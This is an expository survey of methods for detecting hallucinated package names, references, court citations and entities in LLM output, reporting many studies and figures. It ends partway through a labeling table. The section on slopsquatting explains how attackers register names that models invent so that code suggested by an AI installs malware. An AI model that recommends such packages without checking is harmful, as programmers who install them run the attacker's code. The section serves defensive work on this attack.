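Spracklen and colleagues also tested an alternative that needs no registry. They sampled valid and invented names from the models' Python output and asked four models, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" Each model judged names from its own code and from other models' code.

| Model | Own names: precision, recall | Other models' names: precision, recall |
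|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| CodeLlama | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.66 |

Three of the four models were right more than 75% of the time when judging whether package names they had generated were valid. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. Spracklen and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit understanding of their own patterns of error. But the results could also reflect a general familiarity with package names, since GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on other models' inventions than on its own, and DeepSeek did about equally well on both.

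A score of 0.89 would also produce many false alarms at a realistic base rate. If a model judges 89% of invented names and 89% of real ones correctly, and 5% of names are invented, only 30% of the names it flags are actually invented. The figure for Churilov's uncorrected lookup was 80% at a similar base rate.

When Spracklen and colleagues used the models' verdicts on package validity to trigger up to five new attempts, DeepSeek's rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 13.0%. CodeLlama's rate fell only from 26.3% to 25.5%, because it labeled nearly every package valid and so triggered few new attempts.

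### Retrieval and self-refinement compared

Registry data can also help before the model answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database of package descriptions for ones that fit the task and adds them to the prompt. This makes real package names more likely, but the model can still invent one.

Djire and colleagues compared retrieval with self-refinement and several ways of choosing tokens. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 tasks in each of four languages, using registry lists from 4 March 2026. The rates in the table are pooled within each model, then averaged across the models.

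| Language | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Self-refinement | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| All four | 29.7% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 18.1% |
| All four, false name in the prompt | 73.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

Retrieval cut the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm index or the retrieval settings caused this, so the problem may be with one database rather than with retrieval in general.

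Self-refinement averaged a hallucination rate of 25.6%, the same as greedy decoding, which doesn't ask the model to check its answer. Whether self-refinement helps seems to depend on the model, as it did for DeepSeek and CodeLlama in the earlier study. It was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B in every language, but it more than doubled the larger DeepSeek model's rate in Python, from 12.6% to 26.4%.

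The last row comes from a harsher test. Djire and colleagues collected 2,000 invented names, half from Python tasks and half from JavaScript tasks, and confirmed that they were not on PyPI or npm. They then prompted the model to install and use one of these packages, and reused the names for Ruby and Rust. Under ordinary sampling, the average rate of invented names rose to 73%. Greedy decoding did not help, since it only changes how the model picks among likely tokens, and putting a name in the prompt makes it likely. Self-refinement now did almost as well as retrieval, but the average rate was still close to 60% with either.

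A lookup after generation would flag these names whatever the prompt had said, because it only compares strings.

### When the name exists but the package is wrong

An attacker can defeat the lookup by registering an invented name. In this attack, called slopsquatting, the attacker questions popular models, collects package names that do not exist, and uploads malicious code under one of them. When a model later suggests that name to a programmer, the installer finds the package and runs the attacker's code. The blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to a conversation in April 2025 about registries' logs of failed requests. These logs record which non-existent packages people try to install, and those are the names most worth registering.

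Spracklen and colleagues consider filtering against a list of valid packages ineffective because anyone can register an invented name, which then passes the check. On 30 April 2026 Churilov accidentally published a list of names that all five models had invented, and it stayed public until 7 November. By then someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect on registration, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Others may be harmless, since researchers also reserve names to keep attackers from using them.

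About 1% of the names that models invented in April would have passed a lookup in November. Calling the lookup "ineffective" seems too strong for ordinary invented names, but it's fair against a determined attacker, who needs to register only one name that models suggest often. There are also some names that attackers can't register. For example, the npm prefix "@opentelemetry" already has an owner, so no outsider can register "@opentelemetry/auto".

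A lookup can also mislead when a name once belonged to malware. At least 23 of the names the five models suggested had belonged to malicious packages. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, so their names still existed in the registry. A careful checker therefore also searches a database of known malicious packages, as Churilov did.

Checking against an old list wrongly flags genuine packages published since, while checking against a current one misses invented names that someone has since registered. Djire and colleagues report that Krishna and colleagues proposed checking against time-aware registries. To measure a model's hallucination rate, a checker should test whether the package existed when the model wrote the name. This test doesn't protect a programmer from a package that an attacker registered last week. A stricter rule would treat any package newer than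 the model's training data as suspect, because the model cannot have learned its name from that data, but it would also flag good new packages that the model found by searching.

Many companies keep internal packages that no public registry lists, and a lookup flags these as invented unless someone adds them to the list it checks. The opposite error, accepting a package it should flag, is more dangerous. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that if someone publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one, an installer can silently fetch the public package. The lookup would accept the name because it is in the public registry.

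Finally, a package can be real and safe but useless for the task. Djire and colleagues' Package Utility score, which compares a model's recommendations with a reference set of suitable packages, gives some idea of how common this is. On average, only 13% to 15% of the recommended names were in the reference set, although most of the names existed. The score depends heavily on the size of the set. Expanding it from one package to ten lowered the average from 15.5 to 4.3 out of 100, mainly because a model that recommends three packages cannot match more than three of the ten. When the reference set was instead the packages that the same model used in its own code for the task, the average was 21.0, but that version measures consistency as much as usefulness. Among the methods scored, which did not include retrieval, greedy decoding scored highest under every definition of the reference set.

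### Allowing only valid names

If the list of valid names is available anyway, software can apply it while the model is writing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built a system that does this for Python. It watches the output until the model writes "pip install", and from there it permits only tokens that can continue some name on the list:

score of token v = original score, if v can continue a valid name; −∞ otherwise

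A score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero. If the list held only "numpy" and "numba" and the model had written "num", the tokens "py" and "ba" would keep their scores and "eric" would get −∞. The model can end the name only once it has written a complete name from the list.

The list of real packages has 706,618 names from PyPI. Converting it for token-by-token search is a one-time step that takes about four seconds, and the system then makes responses 7% to 28% slower. In tests on five open models, 3.3% to 8.4% of recommended packages were invented under normal generation. The rate was 2.0% to 7.6% with self-refinement, 3.3% to 5.9% with retrieval, and zero with PackMonitor. Fine-tuning, the strongest method in the study by Spracklen and colleagues, reduced DeepSeek's rate to 2.7% but halved its score on a standard coding test.

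The zero follows from the design, because the same list restricts the names the model can produce and is used to check them. The model can still pick the wrong package. If it would otherwise have invented a name, it has to produce a registered one instead, which may belong to an unrelated package or a malicious lookalike, and a lookup won't catch the error. This risk is plausible, because 54 of the 104 names invented by all five models in Churilov's study are a single edit away from the name of a registered package.

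The PackMonitor paper acknowledges that a valid package may not work with the rest of the code. It reports unchanged scores on HumanEval, a test in which models write short functions, but the restriction acts only on installation commands, so it could hardly have changed those scores. The restriction doesn't yet cover import statements or the separate files in which many projects list their packages. PackMonitor also has to run inside the software that generates the text, with access to the score of every token, so anyone who receives only the finished code still has to look up the package names.

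## How are invented references and court cases checked?

A package registry has a complete list of its packages, but no catalogue lists every published article, book, thesis and report. The big research indexes cover most journal articles and many preprints, but their coverage of old books, small journals and work in languages other than English is less complete. A reference missing from all of them may be invented, or it may be real but not indexed.

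References are also messier than package names, because authors abbreviate titles, drop subtitles, misspell names and cite the preprint of a paper published a year later. A checker has to allow for these differences, but each allowance also lets some invented references through.

### From a reference to a verdict

Checking tools differ in detail, but a thorough check goes roughly like this:

1. Extract each reference and split it into title, authors, year, journal and identifier.
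2. Set aside entries that are not academic works, such as news stories.
3. Look up the identifier. This is usually a DOI, a permanent code registered for one publication, or a PubMed number, its equivalent in biomedicine.
4. Search several bibliographic databases for the title.
5. Compare the title with the closest records, allowing for small differences.
6. Compare the authors, year and journal.
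7. Give a verdict.

*HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes one such tool and divides the work into extraction, recognition (splitting the reference into its parts) and matching. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes another, which validates references against several databases at once. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) also retrieves the bibliographic record rather than relying on a model's answer about the reference.

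| Verdict | Typical findings |
|---|---|
| Real | A record has the same title, and the other fields agree |
| Real with errors | A record has the same title, but the year, an author or the identifier is wrong |
| Invented | No record has the title, although the databases cover the journal named |
| Undecided | No record has the title, and the databases may not cover this kind of source |

*CiteAudit* (2026), which introduces a test set for such tools, separates the middle two verdicts in a similar way. It uses "hallucinated" only for wholly fabricated references and treats typing errors and incomplete details as ordinary citation mistakes.

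One common way to compare titles counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

### A real identifier attached to an invented paper

Suppose a model writes this invented reference and adds a DOI that works:

> M. Alvarez and T. Lindqvist, "Detecting fabricated citations in large language models using semantic entropy", *Nature*, 2023.

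The DOI leads to a real paper, "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy", which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. A tool that tests only whether the DOI works would accept the reference.

Comparing the titles helps only to a degree, because papers on the same subject share stock phrases and an invented title can closely resemble a real one. Here, it takes 11 edits to turn the invented title into the real one, and the longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is 0.86. A genuine reference to the same paper that carelessly puts "hallucination" and "model" in the singular needs two edits in 72 characters and scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the genuine reference and rejects the invented one, while a threshold of 0.8 accepts both.

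The other fields show that the DOI does not belong to the reference, since no author matches and the year is wrong. The cited paper could still exist under a different DOI, so the checker has to search for its title separately. If the search finds the paper, the reference is real but has the wrong identifier. If it finds nothing, the reference is almost certainly invented, because the databases cover *Nature* thoroughly.

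Maxim Topaz and colleagues applied this rule to almost 2.5 million biomedical papers in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology, they checked 97.1 million references against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classified a mismatched reference as fabricated if none of the four had the cited work, and as a reference error if it matched a real publication under another identifier.

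The share of PubMed-indexed papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In that analysis, Topaz and colleagues used AI to distinguish fabricated references from formatting differences, and validated that step on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that many details of the method were missing.

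The audit left out about 28 million further references that had no identifier it could check. Fabricated references are probably more common among these, because a model that invents a paper may well invent its DOI too, or give none.

### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched by title instead, so they could include references without identifiers. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

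The researchers first searched an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the remaining 4.9% were not academic works, or had titles that the software had cut in the wrong place. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out the non-academic entries, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. The researchers then extracted the titles again and repeated the search, which reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining references, and accepted a reference if they found a clear record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

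Some real works still fail to match after all this. Zhao and colleagues therefore never call any single reference invented. They use the years before ChatGPT to estimate how many references fail for ordinary reasons, and attribute the later excess to language models:

estimated invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the years before language models

For example, if 100 in every 10,000 references failed to match in 2021 and 140 do now, about 40 of those 140 are probably invented. This method estimates how common invented references are but doesn't identify them, so an editor can't use it to check a particular bibliography.

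The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming the trends up to August continued. Almost two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers analysed a random 10% of recent papers.

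Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative. Their method accepts titles with misspellings or odd formatting, and it checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. An invented title also passes if enough papers have copied it that Google Scholar lists it as a cited work.

All of these lower the estimate, but it could also be too high if unmatched references have become more common for another reason, such as AI search tools leading authors to real but obscure sources that the indexes miss. The estimated share of invented references is higher in arXiv subfields where more of the writing shows signs of AI (a correlation of 0.44). This is consistent with language models inventing references, but also with the alternative, since authors who write with AI probably search with it too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well for niche venues,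 heavily mathematical papers and fields whose references omit titles.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, so their results there can be compared. The *Lancet* figures imply that about 0.008% of the references checked in 2025 papers were fabricated, roughly one-thirtieth of the 0.27% in the table. References without usable identifiers must account for part of this gap. The standard of proof may also contribute, because the *Lancet* audit had to establish each fabrication separately, while the other counts an excess. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures. Both audits find that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

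Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and they seem to catch non-existent references mostly by rejecting manuscripts for other faults.

Journals did no better. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. If some of these were real works missing from the databases, editors had no reason to remove them, and the journals caught a somewhat larger share of the truly invented ones. *Hallucination Detector* reports that the company GPTZero found 100 hallucinated references in the 4,841 papers accepted for 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five referees had reviewed each paper. Correction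 after publication is even rarer. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in which the *Lancet* audit found a fabricated reference.

### How often are citation checkers wrong?

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including untraceable works, wrong authors and faulty DOIs. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

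| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the good references. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad references on this test. HalRef is designed for papers in one computational linguistics society's two-column format, which may explain some of its errors.

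These false positive rates matter more than the recall, because most references are real. If 1.91% of references are invented, the rate estimated for SSRN, and RefChecker performs as it did in the test, only about 4% of its flags would be for invented references. In a bibliography of 50 real references, it would flag about 25. The test is small, though, and 26 of the 33 problems come from one document, so the tools could rank differently on another set of papers.

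Badalova and Mayr trace the errors to references that the software extracts wrongly from PDF files, incomplete records, gaps in the databases and limits on how often a tool may query them. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of three collections, two of them devoted to computing and computational linguistics, so it will often miss work from other fields. The two large audits reduced such errors by searching repeatedly, ending with Google Scholar, which covers more than the other indexes.

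The study gives no separate figures for old, obscure or non-English works. The best measurement of errors caused by gaps in a database comes from law.

### Court cases

American lawyers cite a case by its name and its place in a published series of decisions. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, page 348. Models attach these numbers to the wrong case, as they do with other identifiers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found a model citing "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that place is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Looking up only the number would not catch this error, so a checker has to compare the name as well.

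CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, offers a citation lookup. According to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the public page handles one citation at a time, while a version for programmers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations and flags those it can't find. The fullest US collections are commercial, but Canada has a free national database, CanLII, that is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Failing to find a recent case in CanLII is therefore much stronger evidence that it was invented than failing to find one in a free US database.

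Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains the most widely used list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November, when Robert (2026) reported on it in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. The list includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and mentioned it in a decision that Charlotin could find, so it undercounts invented citations by an unknown amount.

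The quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. The latest figure covers less than eight weeks, and courts may take months to rule on a filing, but the decline began well before that. Charlotin credits better models and tools. In June, Liu and colleagues found that cases were growing steadily and warned that newer models were not reliably better. On 92 drafting prompts, the hallucinated share of citations was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so the results don't contradict a later improvement.

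Drafting with a search tool helps but doesn't guarantee accuracy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products with retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those products are now at least a year old.

To test automatic checkers, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements about cases, most of them wrong, that language models had written. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the set contain an error. Some refer to no real case or pair one case's name with another's number. Others have a wrong page, an altered quotation or a false account of what the court decided.

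The checkers were language models working as agents, with access to legal databases and web search. Each could take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but three in five of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in Anthropic's software for coding agents, missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. All of the agents would have lower precision on a brief with fewer errors than this test set. A few of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, because the agents also found more than ten mistakes made by the people who wrote the briefs.

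Gaps in the database account for many of the other false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup does not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. The rates differed because Gemini, the weaker model, tended to treat a failed lookup as proof that the citation was hallucinated, while GPT-5 searched other sources and confirmed 40 of the citations.

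In October 2026, Georgia Tech announced the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, which extracts the case citations from a document and checks whether each one is authentic and supports the text. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), the developers write rules for a language model's output as ordinary code, and the software reruns the model until its output satisfies them. This should make the output more regular, but a well-formed answer can still be wrong. The team ran the tool on 26 court filings with falsified citations, which took about eight minutes per document. The announcement doesn't report recall or a false positive rate, so the tool's accuracy is unknown.

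### When the source exists but does not support the claim

A reference can pass every check so far and still mislead. Stephen Turner, who writes about computing in biology, cited a 2009 paper by Vicens and Bourne when he should have cited their 2007 paper. Both papers exist, so looking up the reference would not reveal the mistake. In *Agent Skill* (2026), Turner says he thinks models invent references much less than they used to, but that it is still too easy to make a claim stronger than its source. Zhao and colleagues think real references that don't support the claims they are cited for are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect.

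A program can detect some of these errors by searching the full text of the source, without judging its meaning. In one court filing, a lawyer included a quotation from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* that described a lawyer's duty to supervise as "nondelegable". The case is real and the citation is correct, but the quoted words are not in the opinion.

Paraphrases are harder to check. A checker has to obtain the source, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. An LLM judge does the last step, so the result depends on the model's accuracy even though the evidence is external.

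In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) measured that step separately. The judge received a paragraph from a legal document with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. It answered yes or no to whether the source supported the point and gave its reasons. To create errors, Verma replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document, another case cited nearby, or a different page of the same case.

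These are results for some of the 14 model configurations on court opinions:

| Judge | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
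| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

Every model judge detected citations to sources on a different subject, but the judges missed between 39% and 63% of the errors when the cited page came from the right case and concerned a related matter. Verma found that judges often accepted a citation because its topic matched, even though the page did not establish the point. Recall for wrong pages was higher on legal briefs, from 52% to 83%. Prompting the judges to check whether the cited page supported the claim raised recall on both kinds of document, but also raised the share of good citations flagged.

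The labels are imperfect. A citation moved by a few pages may still be supported, because a court may repeat itself, and some of the original citations may have been wrong. Legal analysts judged 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are therefore probably correct readings, but label errors on this scale can't explain misses of 40% or more.

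Liu and colleagues tested agents that had to find the sources as well as read them. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of false accounts of a decision, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Page numbers were harder to check partly because a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

Suppose 5 of every 100 citations in a brief point to the wrong page, and the model judges perform as they did on court opinions. GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two and wrongly flag four. A lawyer could use either model to choose which pages to reread first, but would still need to read the rest.

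## How are names, dates and numbers in ordinary prose checked against outside sources?

A checker can look up a reference by its title and often by an identifier, but names, dates and numbers in ordinary prose usually have neither. They are easiest to check when the model was asked to summarise or answer questions about a document the user supplied, because the checker then needs only that document.

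### Comparing the output with a source document

The simplest rule runs named entity recognition on both texts and flags whatever appears only in the output:

flagged entities = entities in the output − entities in the source

*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) gives an example from a collection of news summaries. One summary mentions Hampshire, but its article doesn't, so the rule flags the name.

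The rule raises false alarms whenever the output words something differently from the source. It flags "WHO" if the source has "World Health Organization", and "12" if the source has "a dozen". A program can expand common abbreviations and convert dates and numbers to a standard form, but it is harder to allow for legitimate inferences. If a memo from September announces an event for "next month", a summary that says "October" is right, even though the memo doesn't contain that word. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) therefore counts an entity as hallucinated only if the document gives no basis for inferring it, which comparing strings can't determine.

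The rule also misses any error built from entities that appear in the source. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, describe a summary that gave the date 27 January 2018. The document was from December 2018 and mentioned Holocaust Remembrance Day on 27 January, so the model had apparently joined parts of two dates. Looser matching makes such misses more common. For example, a program that accepts any matching surname will miss an error where the summary names the wrong member of a family.

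The Microsoft researchers tested the rule on two sets of summaries. Precision was 50% and recall 40% on 1,400 internal summaries, compared with 90% and 57% on 1,700 from SummaC, a public collection. GPT-4, which compared each sentence with the document, had a recall of 66% on the internal set and 74% on SummaC, with precision about as good or better. In a separate sample, which had only 34 faulty outputs, new entities accounted for just 5% of the errors that could be found by checking the source. The rule's recall was higher than 5%, perhaps partly because the test scored whole summaries, so flagging a faulty summary counted as a success even if the flagged entity was correct.

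### Requiring a passage for every entity

Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SafePassage*, ask the model for evidence instead. Their system extracts details such as judges' names and hearing dates from Canadian refugee decisions, in three steps:

1. A language model returns each entity together with a passage copied from the document as evidence.
2. A program searches the document for that passage, and rejects the entity if it finds nothing close enough.
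3. A second model judges whether the passage supports the entity.

The search in step 2 can't insist on an exact copy, because even the best model miscopied about 5% of its passages, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, 42%. Models corrected scanning errors, turning "o ctober 2007" into "October 2007", and in one case left a whole date out of the middle of a passage. The program therefore uses Smith–Waterman alignment, a method from biology for comparing sequences, to find the stretch of the document that best matches the copy:

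alignment score = matching characters / length of the alignment

In one example, 31 of 35 characters match, for a score of 0.89. The system accepts any score of 0.6 or higher, so it can accept a copy with a wrong digit, since "july 24, 2012" and "july 25, 2012" score 0.92. This does little harm, because step 3 uses the document's own wording rather than the model's copy.

Step 3 is needed because a genuine passage can still be poor evidence. For example, "The claimant joe burrow" does not show that Joe Burrow was the judge. For this step, Barrow and colleagues use a small model trained in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Given "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012" and "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", the model outputs the probability that the first implies the second. The simple rule fails when formats differ, but the model handles these differences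 much better.

The best version caught 86% of the unsupported entities, and 93% of its flags were correct. GPT-4.1 in the same role caught 78% with 88% precision, at roughly 2,000 times the cost per entity. The small model caught only 21% without training for the task, which used about 40,000 labels from a language model and 500 from a person. The task was also narrow. It covered seven kinds of entity in one kind of document, where the evidence is usually within a few words of the entity. When a conclusion depends on two distant sentences, there is no single passage to copy as evidence.

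### Linking a name to the right person

A checker that hasn't been given a document has to find a source. For a name, this is often an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia or its companion database, Wikidata. Choosing the right entry is called entity linking. Software collects the entries with that name and picks the one that best fits the context, as *Measuring text summarization factuality using atomic facts entailment metrics* (2024) explains.

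A checker can compare facts as well as names. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, by Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, describes systems that turn a model's output into triples of subject, relation and object. The systems then look up these triples in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in the same form. For example, the claim that Jon Fosse won his Nobel Prize in 2021 becomes a triple with 2021 as its object. If the graph gives 2023, the lookup shows that the claimed date is wrong.

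Checking one fact at a time can miss errors when people share a name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had Llama 2 write a biography of Dick Hanley, which said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but for different men. One Dick Hanley, a swimmer, was born in 1936, and another, from American football, died in 1970.

Chiang and Lee's remedy is to group all the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, link the group to one entry, and check every fact against only that entry. One biography of "John Hemming" mixed details of three men. All of its facts were supported when checked one by one, but only 71% were when they had to fit a single person. In biographies by two open models, people who applied this rule gave scores 8% to 16% lower than fact-by-fact checking did. The models are from 2023, and the test was deliberately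 hard, using 500 names that each belonged to 4.6 people on average. Linking also can't help when the right person has no entry, because the software may choose a namesake and make true details look false.

### Splitting a text into single facts

The fact-by-fact score in these examples is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced to measure how accurate a long text is. It breaks the text into atomic facts and counts how many of them a chosen source supports:

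FActScore = supported facts / all facts

Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 183 people, which contained 26 to 41 facts each on average. Checking one biography by hand against Wikipedia cost $4. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts, with the share falling from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o scored 94.5% on the same task in biographies of 100 words and 90.5% in biographies of about 500. Some of the improvement over ChatGPT comes from the checker, which confirmed more facts because it searched the web as well as Wikipedia.

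To avoid the cost of human checking, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true or false. The best variants' average scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but errors on individual facts can cancel out in an average. A program that wrongly accepts five facts and wrongly rejects five others gets the total right despite making ten errors. Detecting a hallucinated entity depends on judging individual facts correctly, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that their program does this imperfectly.

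SAFE, a 2024 system, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the response into facts and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It then discards irrelevant facts. For each remaining fact, it runs up to five rounds of searches, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes, and then judges whether the results support the fact. The original version used GPT-3.5, according to Bang and colleagues.

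Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared both systems with their own, BAFE, on 786 facts that three people had checked with full internet access.

| Method | Where it looks | Agreement with people | Minutes per response | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | 0.7 | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per fact | 84.5% | 28.7 | $0.49 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | 7.2 | $0.07 |

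FActScore did worst mainly because it checked statements against too few pages. For example, it rejected the correct statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked the Wikipedia page of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which doesn't name the film's director, and not the film's own page, which does.

SAFE is slow because the work grows with the number of facts. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured about 94 searches and 125 language model calls per response. Later systems are faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) combined extracting and judging claims into one step, which took 9.5 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for the two steps in an earlier pipeline.

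Retrieving more text doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. In one experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged sentences using the top ten search results and flagged only 16% of the unsupported ones. With twenty results it flagged 11%, and with extracts from full web pages 9%, perhaps because irrelevant text interfered. A second search aimed at the parts of a sentence that the first had left unresolved raised the share to 52%, but the share of supported sentences wrongly flagged also rose, from about 5% to 11%.

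Splitting text into single facts can itself cause errors. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is impossible to check if the film's name was in the previous sentence. *VeriFact* (2025) was designed to complete such facts and recover any that splitting left out. In medical text, *MedSNIP* (2026) found that verdicts were more accurate when a checker kept related facts together in short snippets. But when GPT-5.4 built the snippets in a separate step, the whole process cost 19% more than checking single facts.

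Obeso and colleagues object that rewording also loses the link to the original words. Suppose a model writes "He won it in 2021" and the checker rewrites this as "Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2021". A verdict of "false" doesn't show whether the name, the prize or the year is wrong, so a program has to work out which of the original words to mark.

### A model that marks entities and searches for each one

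Obeso and colleagues needed to know exactly which words were wrong, because they used the labels to train probes. Their pipeline therefore leaves the text as it is and has a language model mark it:

1. A model answers prompts that call for many specific details. Obeso and colleagues used the 2,280 prompts of LongFact, a collection published with SAFE, and added about ten times as many. These cover specialised topics, famous people, landmark court cases and research questions that ask for references.
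2. Claude 4 Sonnet receives the prompt and the answer, and lists the entities it finds. It should copy the shortest possible span, such as "Sarah Chen" rather than "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT".
3. Claude searches the web for each entity, gives it one of three labels and adds a short explanation.
4. A program finds each span in the original answer and discards any that it can't place.
5. Every token in a span receives the label of that span.

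| Label | Meaning | How the training data treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Claude has verified the entity as correct | Correct |
| Not Supported | The entity appears to be invented or wrong | Hallucinated |
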